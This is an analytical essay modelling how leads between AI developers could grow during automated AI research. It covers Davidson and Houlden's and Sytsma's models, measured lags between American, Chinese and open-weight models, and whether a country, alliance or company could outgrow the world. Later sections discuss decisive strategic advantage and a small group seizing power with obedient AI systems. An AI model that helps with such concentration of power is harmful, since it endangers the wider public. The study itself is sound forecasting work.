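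For capability, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45, based on METR's measurements of the length of task that AI systems can complete. For efficiency he estimates 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Growth accelerated without limit in 49 per cent of the runs, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent. No run in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated without limit, compared with 85 per cent of runs in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

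In this model, a lead is about as likely to widen as to shrink, but it would neither vanish nor become overwhelming. At the central estimate, a 20 per cent lead grows to 23 or 26 per cent by the time the leader reaches 1,000. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, and a shortage of it for either would lower the exponent.

### A model with limits

Davidson and Houlden's model includes the limits of software. It begins on the day a company deploys AI systems that can do all of its AI research, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's stock of chips stays fixed after that day.

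The model advances one doubling of software at a time. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, as the growth equation implies. The model's λ is already reduced to allow for the share of progress that depends on experiments. After every doubling, the model subtracts a constant from r, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit. Progress can therefore accelerate at first but must slow down later.

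| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from adding researchers in parallel, λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden treat each tenfold increase as one year of AI progress at the recent pace. Their simulations gave a 57 per cent chance of at least three years of progress in one year, and an 18 per cent chance of at least ten. The chances of the same progress in four months were 41 and 12 per cent. Davidson and Houlden ask readers to take only one significant figure seriously, so the two main results are about 60 and 20 per cent.

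They also tried two variations. Allowing for the time it takes to train each new generation of models hardly changed the results. The other variation let automation build up over five years, and assumed higher returns and more distant limits to match the earlier starting point. This left the chance of three years of progress in one year at 59 per cent but raised the chance of ten years in one to 32 per cent.

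Most of the compression comes from the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has contributed half of recent AI progress, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. A constant sixfold speed-up would fit that into one year, and 60 per cent of their range for the initial speed-up (on the logarithmic scale they use) lies above six. Fitting ten years of AI progress into one year would take a constant 20-fold speed-up, and 17 per cent of the range lies above that. These percentages almost match the simulated ones, so the runs in which progress later accelerates and those in which it slows seem to roughly cancel out.

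The size of the lead also depends heavily on how much automation speeds up research. Before automation, software in the model doubles every three months, so a leader three months ahead has software at twice its competitor's level. If both automate on reaching the same software level and research becomes eight times faster, the ratio between them rises to 2 to the power of 8, or 256. A speed-up of 2 would give a ratio of only 4, while a speed-up of 32 would give over 4 billion.

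Acceleration after that adds less. At the median values, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit. If each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the growth rate by then is only about a quarter higher than on the day of automation. The peak ratio would be roughly 1,000 instead of 256. The highest starting exponent their ranges allow is 1.43, so the rows for p = 1.5 and p = 2 in the first table lie outside the model.

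These ratios measure research labour, so a thousandfold ratio doesn't mean that the leader's AI is a thousand times as clever. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a much larger step, a millionfold increase in effective compute, might give a company 1,000 times as many AI systems, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast.

### Are the inputs more than guesses?

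Critics have objected that the model looks far more rigorous than its evidence allows. The clearest example is its estimate of the distance to the limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human brain performs roughly 10^24 calculations while growing up, and suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28. Matching the brain would then reduce the calculations needed by about four factors of ten, or two to six after allowing for uncertainty.

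To go beyond the brain, Davidson and Houlden list possible improvements and guess the size of each. Learning from more data might save a factor of 10 to 100,000, better data 3 to 300, and a fundamentally better learning algorithm 3 to 30. They don't explain why the last range stops at 30 rather than 300 or 3 million. Multiplying all the guesses gives 4 to 14 factors of ten, but they cut the upper end to 10 factors of ten because some gains may overlap. The largest measured improvement they mention is two factors of ten over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

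Their median for r is based on much the same judgements as Eth and Davidson's range, but it was lowered from 1.7 to 1.2 on the expectation that returns would worsen as software improved.

Estimates of the initial speed-up come partly from asking AI researchers how much faster they would work with abundant help. Different versions of the question gave 10-, 21- and 28-fold, and a simple economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8-fold because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains.

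They accept most of this criticism in advance. Under the heading "Garbage in, garbage out", they warn of massive uncertainty in every input, especially the limits. The objection weakens some results more than others. An error in the limits mainly affects the chance of ten years of progress in one, which requires both distant limits and returns that stay high until software is close to them. The chance of three years in one depends much more on the initial speed-up. Leads also depend heavily on the speed-up, because it is used as an exponent. A guess that is wrong by a factor of two therefore squares the ratio or reduces it to its square root.

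### When both competitors reach the same ceiling

As in the earlier race at p = 2, a shared ceiling eventually closes any lead between equal competitors. To see how this works with an exponent closer to the published estimates, suppose both competitors' software follows

dA/dt = kA^1.1 × (1 − A/1,000,000)

The last factor stops progress at a level of one million, which makes the growth curve S-shaped. The exponent of 1.1 corresponds to r = 1.2 and β = 0.5, and a millionfold improvement is the smallest that Davidson and Houlden allow for before software reaches its limits. In this example, software at level 1 doubles every three months. The follower starts at level 1, and the leader starts 3 or 12 months ahead on the same curve.

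| | Follower 3 months behind | Follower 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at the start | 2.1 | 26 |
| Peak ratio | 7 | 810 |
| Levels at the peak (leader, follower) | 200,000 and 29,000 | 490,000 and 600 |
| Ratio when the leader reaches 90 per cent of the ceiling | 2.3 | 470 |
| Time from the peak until the ratio falls below 2 | 4.5 months | 12 months |

The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's peaks when the ceiling has slowed the leader to the follower's growth rate. After that, the follower grows faster and the ratio falls back to 1. Lengthening the lag from three months to twelve makes the peak more than a hundred times as high. When the leader has almost finished improving, a follower three months behind has reached more than two fifths of the leader's level, while one twelve months behind is still near the bottom of the curve.

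Faster research raises the peak ratio without lengthening the window. If both competitors improved eight times as fast and the lag were still three months, the ratio would peak at about 59,000 and fall below 2 about three months later. The window's length is therefore easier to predict than the peak's height. It is roughly the lag plus the time the leader needs to finish improving.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, the limit takes effect earlier because r declines from the first doubling. At the median values, the ratio between two equal competitors would peak around the time r falls to 1, with five sixths of the distance to the limit remaining. It would then shrink slowly over a long stretch of further progress.

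All of this assumes that the leader and the follower face the same ceiling. Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stop for many reasons, most of which would halt it well below the limits of intelligence itself. For example, neural networks may be a poor design compared with what is possible, or the training data may contain too little about some subjects. He leaves open whether every intelligence explosion would end at the same level. If the design is the obstacle, a leader that finds a better one rises above the ceiling, and the follower stays below it until it finds or copies that design.

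Two competitors at the same software ceiling can also differ in power, because one may have more chips. A leader with six times the follower's computing power can run six times as many AI systems, however long the follower has had to catch up in software.

### Using a lead before it closes

A temporary lead could have permanent effects if the leader uses it in time. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example. Cyber operations are mostly digital, so a window of a few months could be enough. They also warn that the prospect of a decisive advantage might lead rivals to threaten or take preemptive action. That danger would begin before the window opened, even if the leader didn't intend to use it.

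Most other uses of a lead take longer. According to Chan and colleagues, even AI systems far better than people may not speed up technological development much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and companies must follow regulations. A leader with a three-month window might design an excellent new weapon but have no factory able to make it before the follower's designs were just as good.

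The leader could also carry its advantage into a second acceleration, in physical industry. Suppose that software that has reached its ceiling can design robots and factories that build more robots and factories, and that this industrial base doubles every year. The leader starts building before the follower, by the length of the lag. When the follower's software catches up, the leader's industrial base is 1.19 times as large as the follower's if the lag was three months, and twice as large if it was twelve. If the industrial base doubled every three months, it would be 2 and 16 times as large, respectively.

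The industrial lead is much smaller than the peak software lead because, in this example, the software lead only lets the leader start earlier. It would be larger if the leader also built faster during the window than the follower could later. Closing the software gap does not close the industrial one, because industry starts growing far from its own ceiling. A factor of 1.19 is almost the same as the 20 per cent head start in the first table. If industry grows exponentially, the lead stays at about 20 per cent. If industry grows with an exponent of 1.5, the lead becomes roughly fourteenfold by the time the leader's industry is 1,000 times the follower's starting size, unless the follower can copy the factories or buy their products.

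## What do the gaps between AI developers show so far?

The calculations so far assumed a starting lead, such as 20 per cent or three months, but three organisations have measured the real lags between AI developers. Epoch AI compares models' scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, compares how well models can hack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including hacking, science and mathematics.

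| Leader and follower | Measured by | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and open-weight models, many tests | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Closed and open-weight models, many tests | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Closed and open-weight models, hacking | AISI | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Closed and open-weight models, hacking | AISI | Open models from April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
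| American and Chinese models, many tests | Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, on average, rose from three months to four, but the choice of method changes the estimate by more than that. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counts the two as level if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If it instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag for 2026 would be six months.

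Individual lags can be far from the average. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, but it did not fully catch up, so the actual lag was longer than four months.

AISI's range for 2026 comes mainly from one model, GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in the network than a model seven months older that was not the best of its time, so its lag there was longer than the headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it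 has fewer tests of that kind.

GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, two newer closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. An early test came in July with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see. A week later, a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI (2026) found it far behind them at hacking. In the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run its own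 code, while the best models did so 20 times on average. The assessment doesn't convert this gap into months.

### How often the top position changes

Leads among the closed developers are shorter. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days. Seventeen models then held the top position between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI.

This is a count of models rather than developers. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 and its o1 led for the next 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. Some changes of leader also involve margins too small to mean much. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 161 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro second with 160. Epoch AI's count, published by early July, lists GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader.

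In the basic model, two equal and isolated competitors never change places. Changes in which American developer leads show that copying, unequal resources or chance can outweigh any advantage the leader gets from its position. Release schedules can also change the leader. If two companies each release a model every 14 weeks, seven weeks apart, and each new model beats the other's latest, the lead changes every seven weeks even though neither company is gaining on the other.

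Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023.

### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

If one developer stays four months behind another on a capability that doubles every D months, the leader's level is always 2 to the power of 4/D times the follower's. The best-known doubling times in AI are for the length of task a model can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. METR measures the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

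| Published trend in task length | Doubling time | Ratio at a four-month lag | Ratio at a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* | 8 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Later readings by AISI and Anthropic, 2026 | 4 months | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| METR, since 2024, as published in January 2026 | 89 days | 2.6 | 5.3 |

These trends cover different tasks and periods, and the last two are competing estimates of recent progress. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives the oldest measurement of hacking ability here, from before the jumps of April 2026. If the doubling time did fall from seven months to 89 days, a follower four months behind would need to cut its lag to about seven weeks to keep the ratio at 1.5.

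Task length is only an indirect measure of software efficiency, the level A in the growth equation. A model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as efficient, and task length increases with larger training runs as well as with better software. If task length is proportional to A^q for some unknown q, a ratio of R in software efficiency becomes a ratio of R^q in task length. If q were 2, the ratio of 2.6 in the table would mean that the leader's software was only 1.6 times as efficient.

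Task length may not even be a fixed power of software efficiency (A). An AI system that never lost track of its work could complete tasks of any length, so task length would become infinite while A was still finite. Accelerating task length is therefore weak evidence that A is accelerating.

CAISI's scale has a clearer meaning because it works like a chess rating, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

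A lag also doesn't measure how far the leader has advanced since it was at the follower's level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, which had come out days before, scored 60. The lag would still have been 3.4 months if Claude Fable 5 had scored 55 or 90.

### What the measurements leave out

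The choice of tests can change the estimated lag by several months. V4 Pro seemed about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, compared with eight on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the gap look large.

Some of the difference comes from tests that have become too easy. On one mathematics contest, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent and V4 Pro 46.

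Developers can also train for public tests. Interconnects describes this as standard industry practice, with many companies buying data for the benchmarks where they are behind. Training for tests seems to help open-weight models more than closed ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between the two is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Adjusting Epoch AI's four-month estimate by that factor would give about eight months. But private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions can be worse than the originals.

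Every published lag compares released models, and developers may have better ones. If a leader holds back its best model for two months and the follower releases at once, a measured lag of four months is actually six. Anthropic gave some partners access to Mythos Preview before it announced the model in April 2026, and Epoch AI's data list an early version without a score. This error could grow as research becomes automated, since a company might keep its best model for its own research while selling a weaker one. Outsiders could correct for the error if developers published the date each model first reached its tested ability.

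Followers' results may also depend on the leaders' models. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that three American security agencies said on 8 September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through distillation. If so, a seven-month lag already includes the benefit of distillation and is a poor guide to how far behind the followers would be without it.

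Distillation may leave gaps in what a model can do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain Kimi K3's poor hacking results. The explanation is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking, so a model trained on their outputs would learn less about it. Nobody has shown that this happened.

### The falling cost of matching a model

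A follower with fewer chips can still match an old model if the computing power needed to reach that level falls quickly enough. Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate of this fall. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations to train and scores 133 on the index. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out a year later, took 4.2 × 10^24 and scores 146. Cunningham and colleagues count 4.5 points as one doubling of efficiency, so the 13-point gain corresponds to about three doublings. The larger training run accounts for about a third of a doubling. The remainder suggests that the computing power needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold in a year.

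This estimate is based on two models from one company, and an error of 4.5 points in either score would double or halve it. V3.2 is also a reasoning model, so some of its improvement comes from using more computing power on each answer. The training figures exclude failed experiments and any help from other companies' models, both of which matter to a follower deciding whether it can afford to catch up.

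Prices fall quickly too, but they measure the cost of using a model, which can differ greatly from the cost of creating one. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later. Profit margins may explain part of that difference. CAISI found that V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability.

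The cost of matching a leader's model can fall quickly without the leader's advantage shrinking. Suppose a follower has the same software as the leader but can afford only a sixth of the computing power for training. The follower matches each of the leader's models a year later if software efficiency rises sixfold a year, and six months later if it rises 36-fold. In both cases, the leader's newest training run uses six times as much computing power as the follower's.

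### Signs of a change of regime

An observer can learn more from the lag and the ratio together than from either alone. The table applies the results for different kinds of growth to what an observer might see. It assumes that the tests are not saturated and that the scale for the ratio has a definite meaning.

| Lag | Ratio | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Growing | Progress feeds on itself, and the follower can repeat it later |
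| Shrinking | Steady | Something outside the race, such as better chips, speeds up both |
| Growing | Growing | The leader has more resources or better automation, or the follower has lost access to chips or to the leader's models |
| Shrinking | Shrinking | The follower copies faster than the leader pulls away |

A lag that lengthens after one developer automates more of its research would be the most direct sign that automation helps the leader more than the follower, but it would appear late. Suppose a company's software doubles every six months until automation makes its research four times faster, and a follower four months behind never automates. For the first four months, the follower is still reaching levels that the leader reached before automating, so the lag stays at four months, even as the ratio of the leader's software level to the follower's rises from 1.6 to 6.3. A year after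 the leader automates, the lag is ten months.

The gap in scores would therefore give an earlier warning, and frontier scores have risen quickly in recent months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above what the trend before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Claude Fable 5 had scored 13 points lower five months earlier, and the usual pace is 14 points a year. Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. A larger training run could also produce the same jump without automated research.

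The gap between the United States and China is poor evidence of the effect of automation. It may have grown to nine months, but Ahmed attributes that to export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation. Comparing American developers with similar numbers of chips would be more informative, especially if one had automated much more of its research than the others. If that company stayed at the top of several indices while its rivals released new models, automation would be a likely cause. The lead would have to last well over six months, because OpenAI led for six months in 2024 and 2025 before losing the top position.

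A change in the lag would also have to be larger than the two-month difference between Epoch AI's two counting rules, and it would have to appear on private tests. If the automation that Anthropic reported for August 2026 sped up its research that month, the lag of a follower four months behind would start to lengthen in December 2026 at the earliest. For a follower seven months behind, the earliest date would be March 2027.

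## Could one country or company outgrow the rest of the world?

The leads measured so far are in AI models, but a country would gain far more power from a lead that spread to its whole economy and kept growing. In a 2025 article for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the country ahead in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output, which would let it dominate other countries without attacking them. He looks only at the economics and sets military responses aside.

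Davidson's argument starts with AI that can do all human work, both physical and mental. A country today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but with such AI it could do so by building more computers and robots. These would produce more output, which could be used to build still more machines. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger, although Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

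If countries were isolated, the largest would pull away as growth accelerated, but growth would have to become much faster than it is today for the gap to become very large. At today's growth rate of 3 per cent a year, an economy 50 per cent larger than another is 14 years ahead. If both later follow the same accelerating path, the larger one stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large as the other economy.

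### Why half of the world's output matters

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson also doubts that the United States could bargain its way to a larger share, because without a deal it would fall behind. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

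A bare majority of output may not be enough in practice for one bloc to outgrow the rest. Davidson's graphs set the exponent p in the growth equation to 2, and with a lower exponent the larger bloc must grow much more to pull away. The table shows how many times the larger bloc's output must multiply before it makes up 99 per cent of the total, if nothing passes between the two blocs.

| Larger bloc's share at the start | p = 1.1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
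|---|---|---|---|
| 51 per cent | 4 × 10²¹ | 200,000 | 2,400 |
| 60 per cent | 310 billion | 1,600 | 200 |
| 75 per cent | 10 million | 150 | 49 |

Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly produce more than half of world output after developing such AI. He draws a comparison with Britain, whose share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If AI multiplied American output by eight relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73 per cent of the total. The same multiple for China would bring its share to two thirds. But the period he chose starts long before the Industrial Revolution. On Maddison's figures, Britain's share only tripled between 1700 and 1870, and if American output tripled relative to the rest of the world's, the United States would produce almost exactly half of the total.

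An alliance could reach the threshold sooner. According to Davidson, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce more than half of world output. His rounded figures add up to 50.5 per cent, or 49 per cent without Australia. The alliance would need nearly every member to take part, including a united European Union.

### What it would cost to stop trading

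No country makes everything it needs. To produce advanced chips without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Because every economy would shrink by the same proportion, a bloc that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could still outgrow the rest.

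The loss might not last long. An economy needs about 1.6 doublings to recover from a threefold fall, which takes 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. The bloc might not have to stop trading, since a credible threat to stop could win it terms that preserve its advantage. It could also withdraw gradually, so its output grows more slowly for a while but never falls.

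This reply depends on both sides losing about the same share of their output. Suppose a country with 60 per cent of world output falls to a third of its former output, while the rest of the world falls only to half. Each side then produces 20 per cent of the old total, and the country has lost its majority. The rest of the world might lose less because it has more suppliers to choose from, or lose more because it had relied on the leader's AI.

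### Keeping technology in and the bloc together

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection because companies profit from sales that help foreigners catch up, as in his example of the German robots. A government could in principle charge other countries for what they learn instead of forbidding such sales, but that would take a lot of coordination. Many Americans would also object to shutting friendly democracies out of trade.

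He therefore thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possibility is a small group that seizes power, uses obedient AI systems to run the government and economy, and blocks any trade that would help others catch up.

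Members of an alliance might also fear one another. If 51 of 100 equal people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone invited to join the first bloc therefore has reason to worry about being left out of the second. Davidson's best answers are that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that within a single country the government could stop a breakaway. Only a shared ideology would help an alliance of independent countries, although he considers an alliance the most likely candidate to outgrow the rest of the world.

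Even a bloc that succeeded might not stay ahead. Once its technology reached physical limits, the others would catch up, as in the earlier examples with a shared ceiling. Davidson suggests that the bloc could keep its lead by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If it took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it had 90 per cent of world output, it would still control them after everyone else had equally good technology.

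### Could a single company do it?

A company starts from a much smaller base than a country. In Davidson's scenario, it first gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Before a rival matches its AI, it must then acquire more machines, factories and other physical capital than the rest of the world combined. Davidson estimates the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion.

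Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left. To overtake the world, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates a doubling about once a year for the period just after AI can do all human work. At that pace the company would have $1.7 trillion, and even doubling every three months would bring it to only $8 trillion.

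Davidson later decided that he had started this calculation at the wrong point. The race to build physical capital should start with the AI that exists after a software intelligence explosion, because that AI might design factories that multiply much faster. He had called success unlikely, but this change made it seem more plausible to him. A company would be better than a country at refusing trades that helped its rivals. But it would also have to keep its own government from intervening, and the government would have strong security reasons to intervene.

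### How short a head start could be enough?

In a discussion of Davidson's article, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a country the size of Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. He expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so the leader would have advanced factories before the follower had comparable AI. Davidson replied that the leader would still need companies like ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the follower instead.

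Kokotajlo made a related argument about gradual progress in 2019. At the time, many people thought that only a sudden jump in AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. In his paraphrase, they expected gradual progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many projects sharing the gains through trade and theft. Rivals would never be far behind, and coalitions would form against whoever was ahead. People who held this view often cited Paul Christiano.

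*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* sets out Kokotajlo's view that, since the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of its rivals could plausibly have conquered them. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common today, so a developer might gain a comparable advantage just by keeping the lead it already had.

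A lead is difficult to keep because shared research shortens it when measured in years, as he recognised when he corrected his argument. Holding a three-year lead through the acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching one to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. He still thought that a company making 30 per cent of the important progress at the start would probably be far enough ahead, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

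Christiano's disagreement with Kokotajlo was narrower than it had seemed. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as growth accelerated, but he did not think the same of companies. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't need to fight its government, because better technology would help it gain control through lobbying, activism and underhand methods.

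Trade limits how far a company or country can outgrow its partners, and the limit depends on how they divide the gains. Suppose a company grows only through trade and keeps half of the gains from every deal. While it produces 1 per cent of world output, its growth rate is 99 times everyone else's. Once it produces half, both sides grow at the same rate and its share stops rising. In general, its share of output approaches its share of the gains. A monopolist that kept 90 per cent of the gains could approach 90 per cent of world output, whereas several companies competing to sell similar AI would each keep much less. Competition between AI companies could therefore prevent domination even if no customer learned to copy them.

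### RAND's model of two economies

Sytsma's RAND model puts some of these arguments into equations. It has a leader and a follower, which may be countries or blocs, and AI that can replace human workers in every task. It tracks three gaps between them, each measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. The technology gap, x, is the same x as in the earlier equations for copying. The deployment gap, z, compares how widely the two economies use AI, and the hardware gap, h, compares their capacity to run it. Together these gaps produce a gap in income per person, y.

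Once the initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = ux + b × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρx + vz − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μy + wh

| Coefficient | What it measures | Sytsma's symbol | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | λ with subscript x | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| v | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | λ with subscript z | −0.36 to −0.09 |
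| w | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | λ with subscript h | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| b | How much an economy learns from using AI | β | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | ρ | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income increases investment in hardware | μ | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back the use of AI | τ | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative u, v or w means the gap would shrink by itself, for example because the follower copies. A positive u means being ahead in technology helps the leader get further ahead. The leader also learns from using AI, but only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so the first equation uses the smaller of z and h. In the second equation, better technology makes AI worth using more widely, but a shortage of hardware limits that expansion. In the third equation, the richer economy spends more on hardware.

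The income gap also depends on how quickly companies invest. If they invest at once, y is x plus the smaller of z and h. If they invest slowly, y starts at only 70 per cent of that sum and reaches the full amount as they build factories and offices.

When both economies have enough hardware, the technology and deployment gaps close if two conditions hold:

u + v < 0 and uv − bρ > 0

The first condition requires the two gaps, taken together, to shrink on their own. The second requires this shrinkage to be stronger than the loop in which better technology leads to wider use and wider use to better technology.

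### Three routes to divergence

The most direct route is self-reinforcing technology, where u is above zero. Since v is always negative in the simulations, any positive u makes uv negative, so the second condition fails and the lead widens.

A lead can also widen through what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, in which u is negative but bρ is larger than uv. Suppose the technology gap would shrink by 15 per cent a year on its own and the deployment gap by 20 per cent, so u is −0.15, v is −0.20 and uv is 0.03. If b and ρ are both 0.2, bρ is 0.04, and the lead widens even though each gap would shrink without the other. It widens very slowly, with the logarithmic gap doubling about every 26 years in the long run. Over that time, a leader 20 per cent ahead would move to 44 per cent ahead.

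The remaining route runs through hardware. When chips or power are scarce, the leader can't use more AI until it builds more capacity, which slows it down. But a richer leader can also build capacity faster than the follower. The lead widens if

bμ > u(w + μ)

which means that the gains from reinvesting income in hardware, and learning from the AI that runs on it, outweigh the tendency of the technology and hardware gaps to close. A shortage that first holds the leader back can later protect its position. Slow investment in other kinds of capital delays the widening of incomes, but it doesn't stop a lead that is already growing through technology and use.

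### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with coefficients drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Each run covered 20 years and began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which the leader also gained ground for reasons outside the equations. At the top of the range, a 24-month head start could give the leader a sevenfold lead in technology, deployment and hardware before any feedback.

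| Length of head start | Runs that converge, fast investment | Runs that converge, slow investment | Hundredfold income gap by year 20, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap by year 20, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

With a hundredfold gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income. The remaining runs diverged without reaching that threshold. On average, the leader in these runs was only about 30 per cent richer than the follower after 20 years, but Sytsma counts them as cases of decisive economic advantage because the gap was still growing.

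Self-reinforcing technology was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96 per cent. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 of the others and the development flywheel for 2. With b and ρ spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 86 per cent of the draws with a negative u satisfy the flywheel's condition. Even so, the flywheel rarely accounts for the gap, because wider use of AI soon runs into a shortage of hardware and the reinvestment loop takes over.

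In Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

### How much depends on one coefficient

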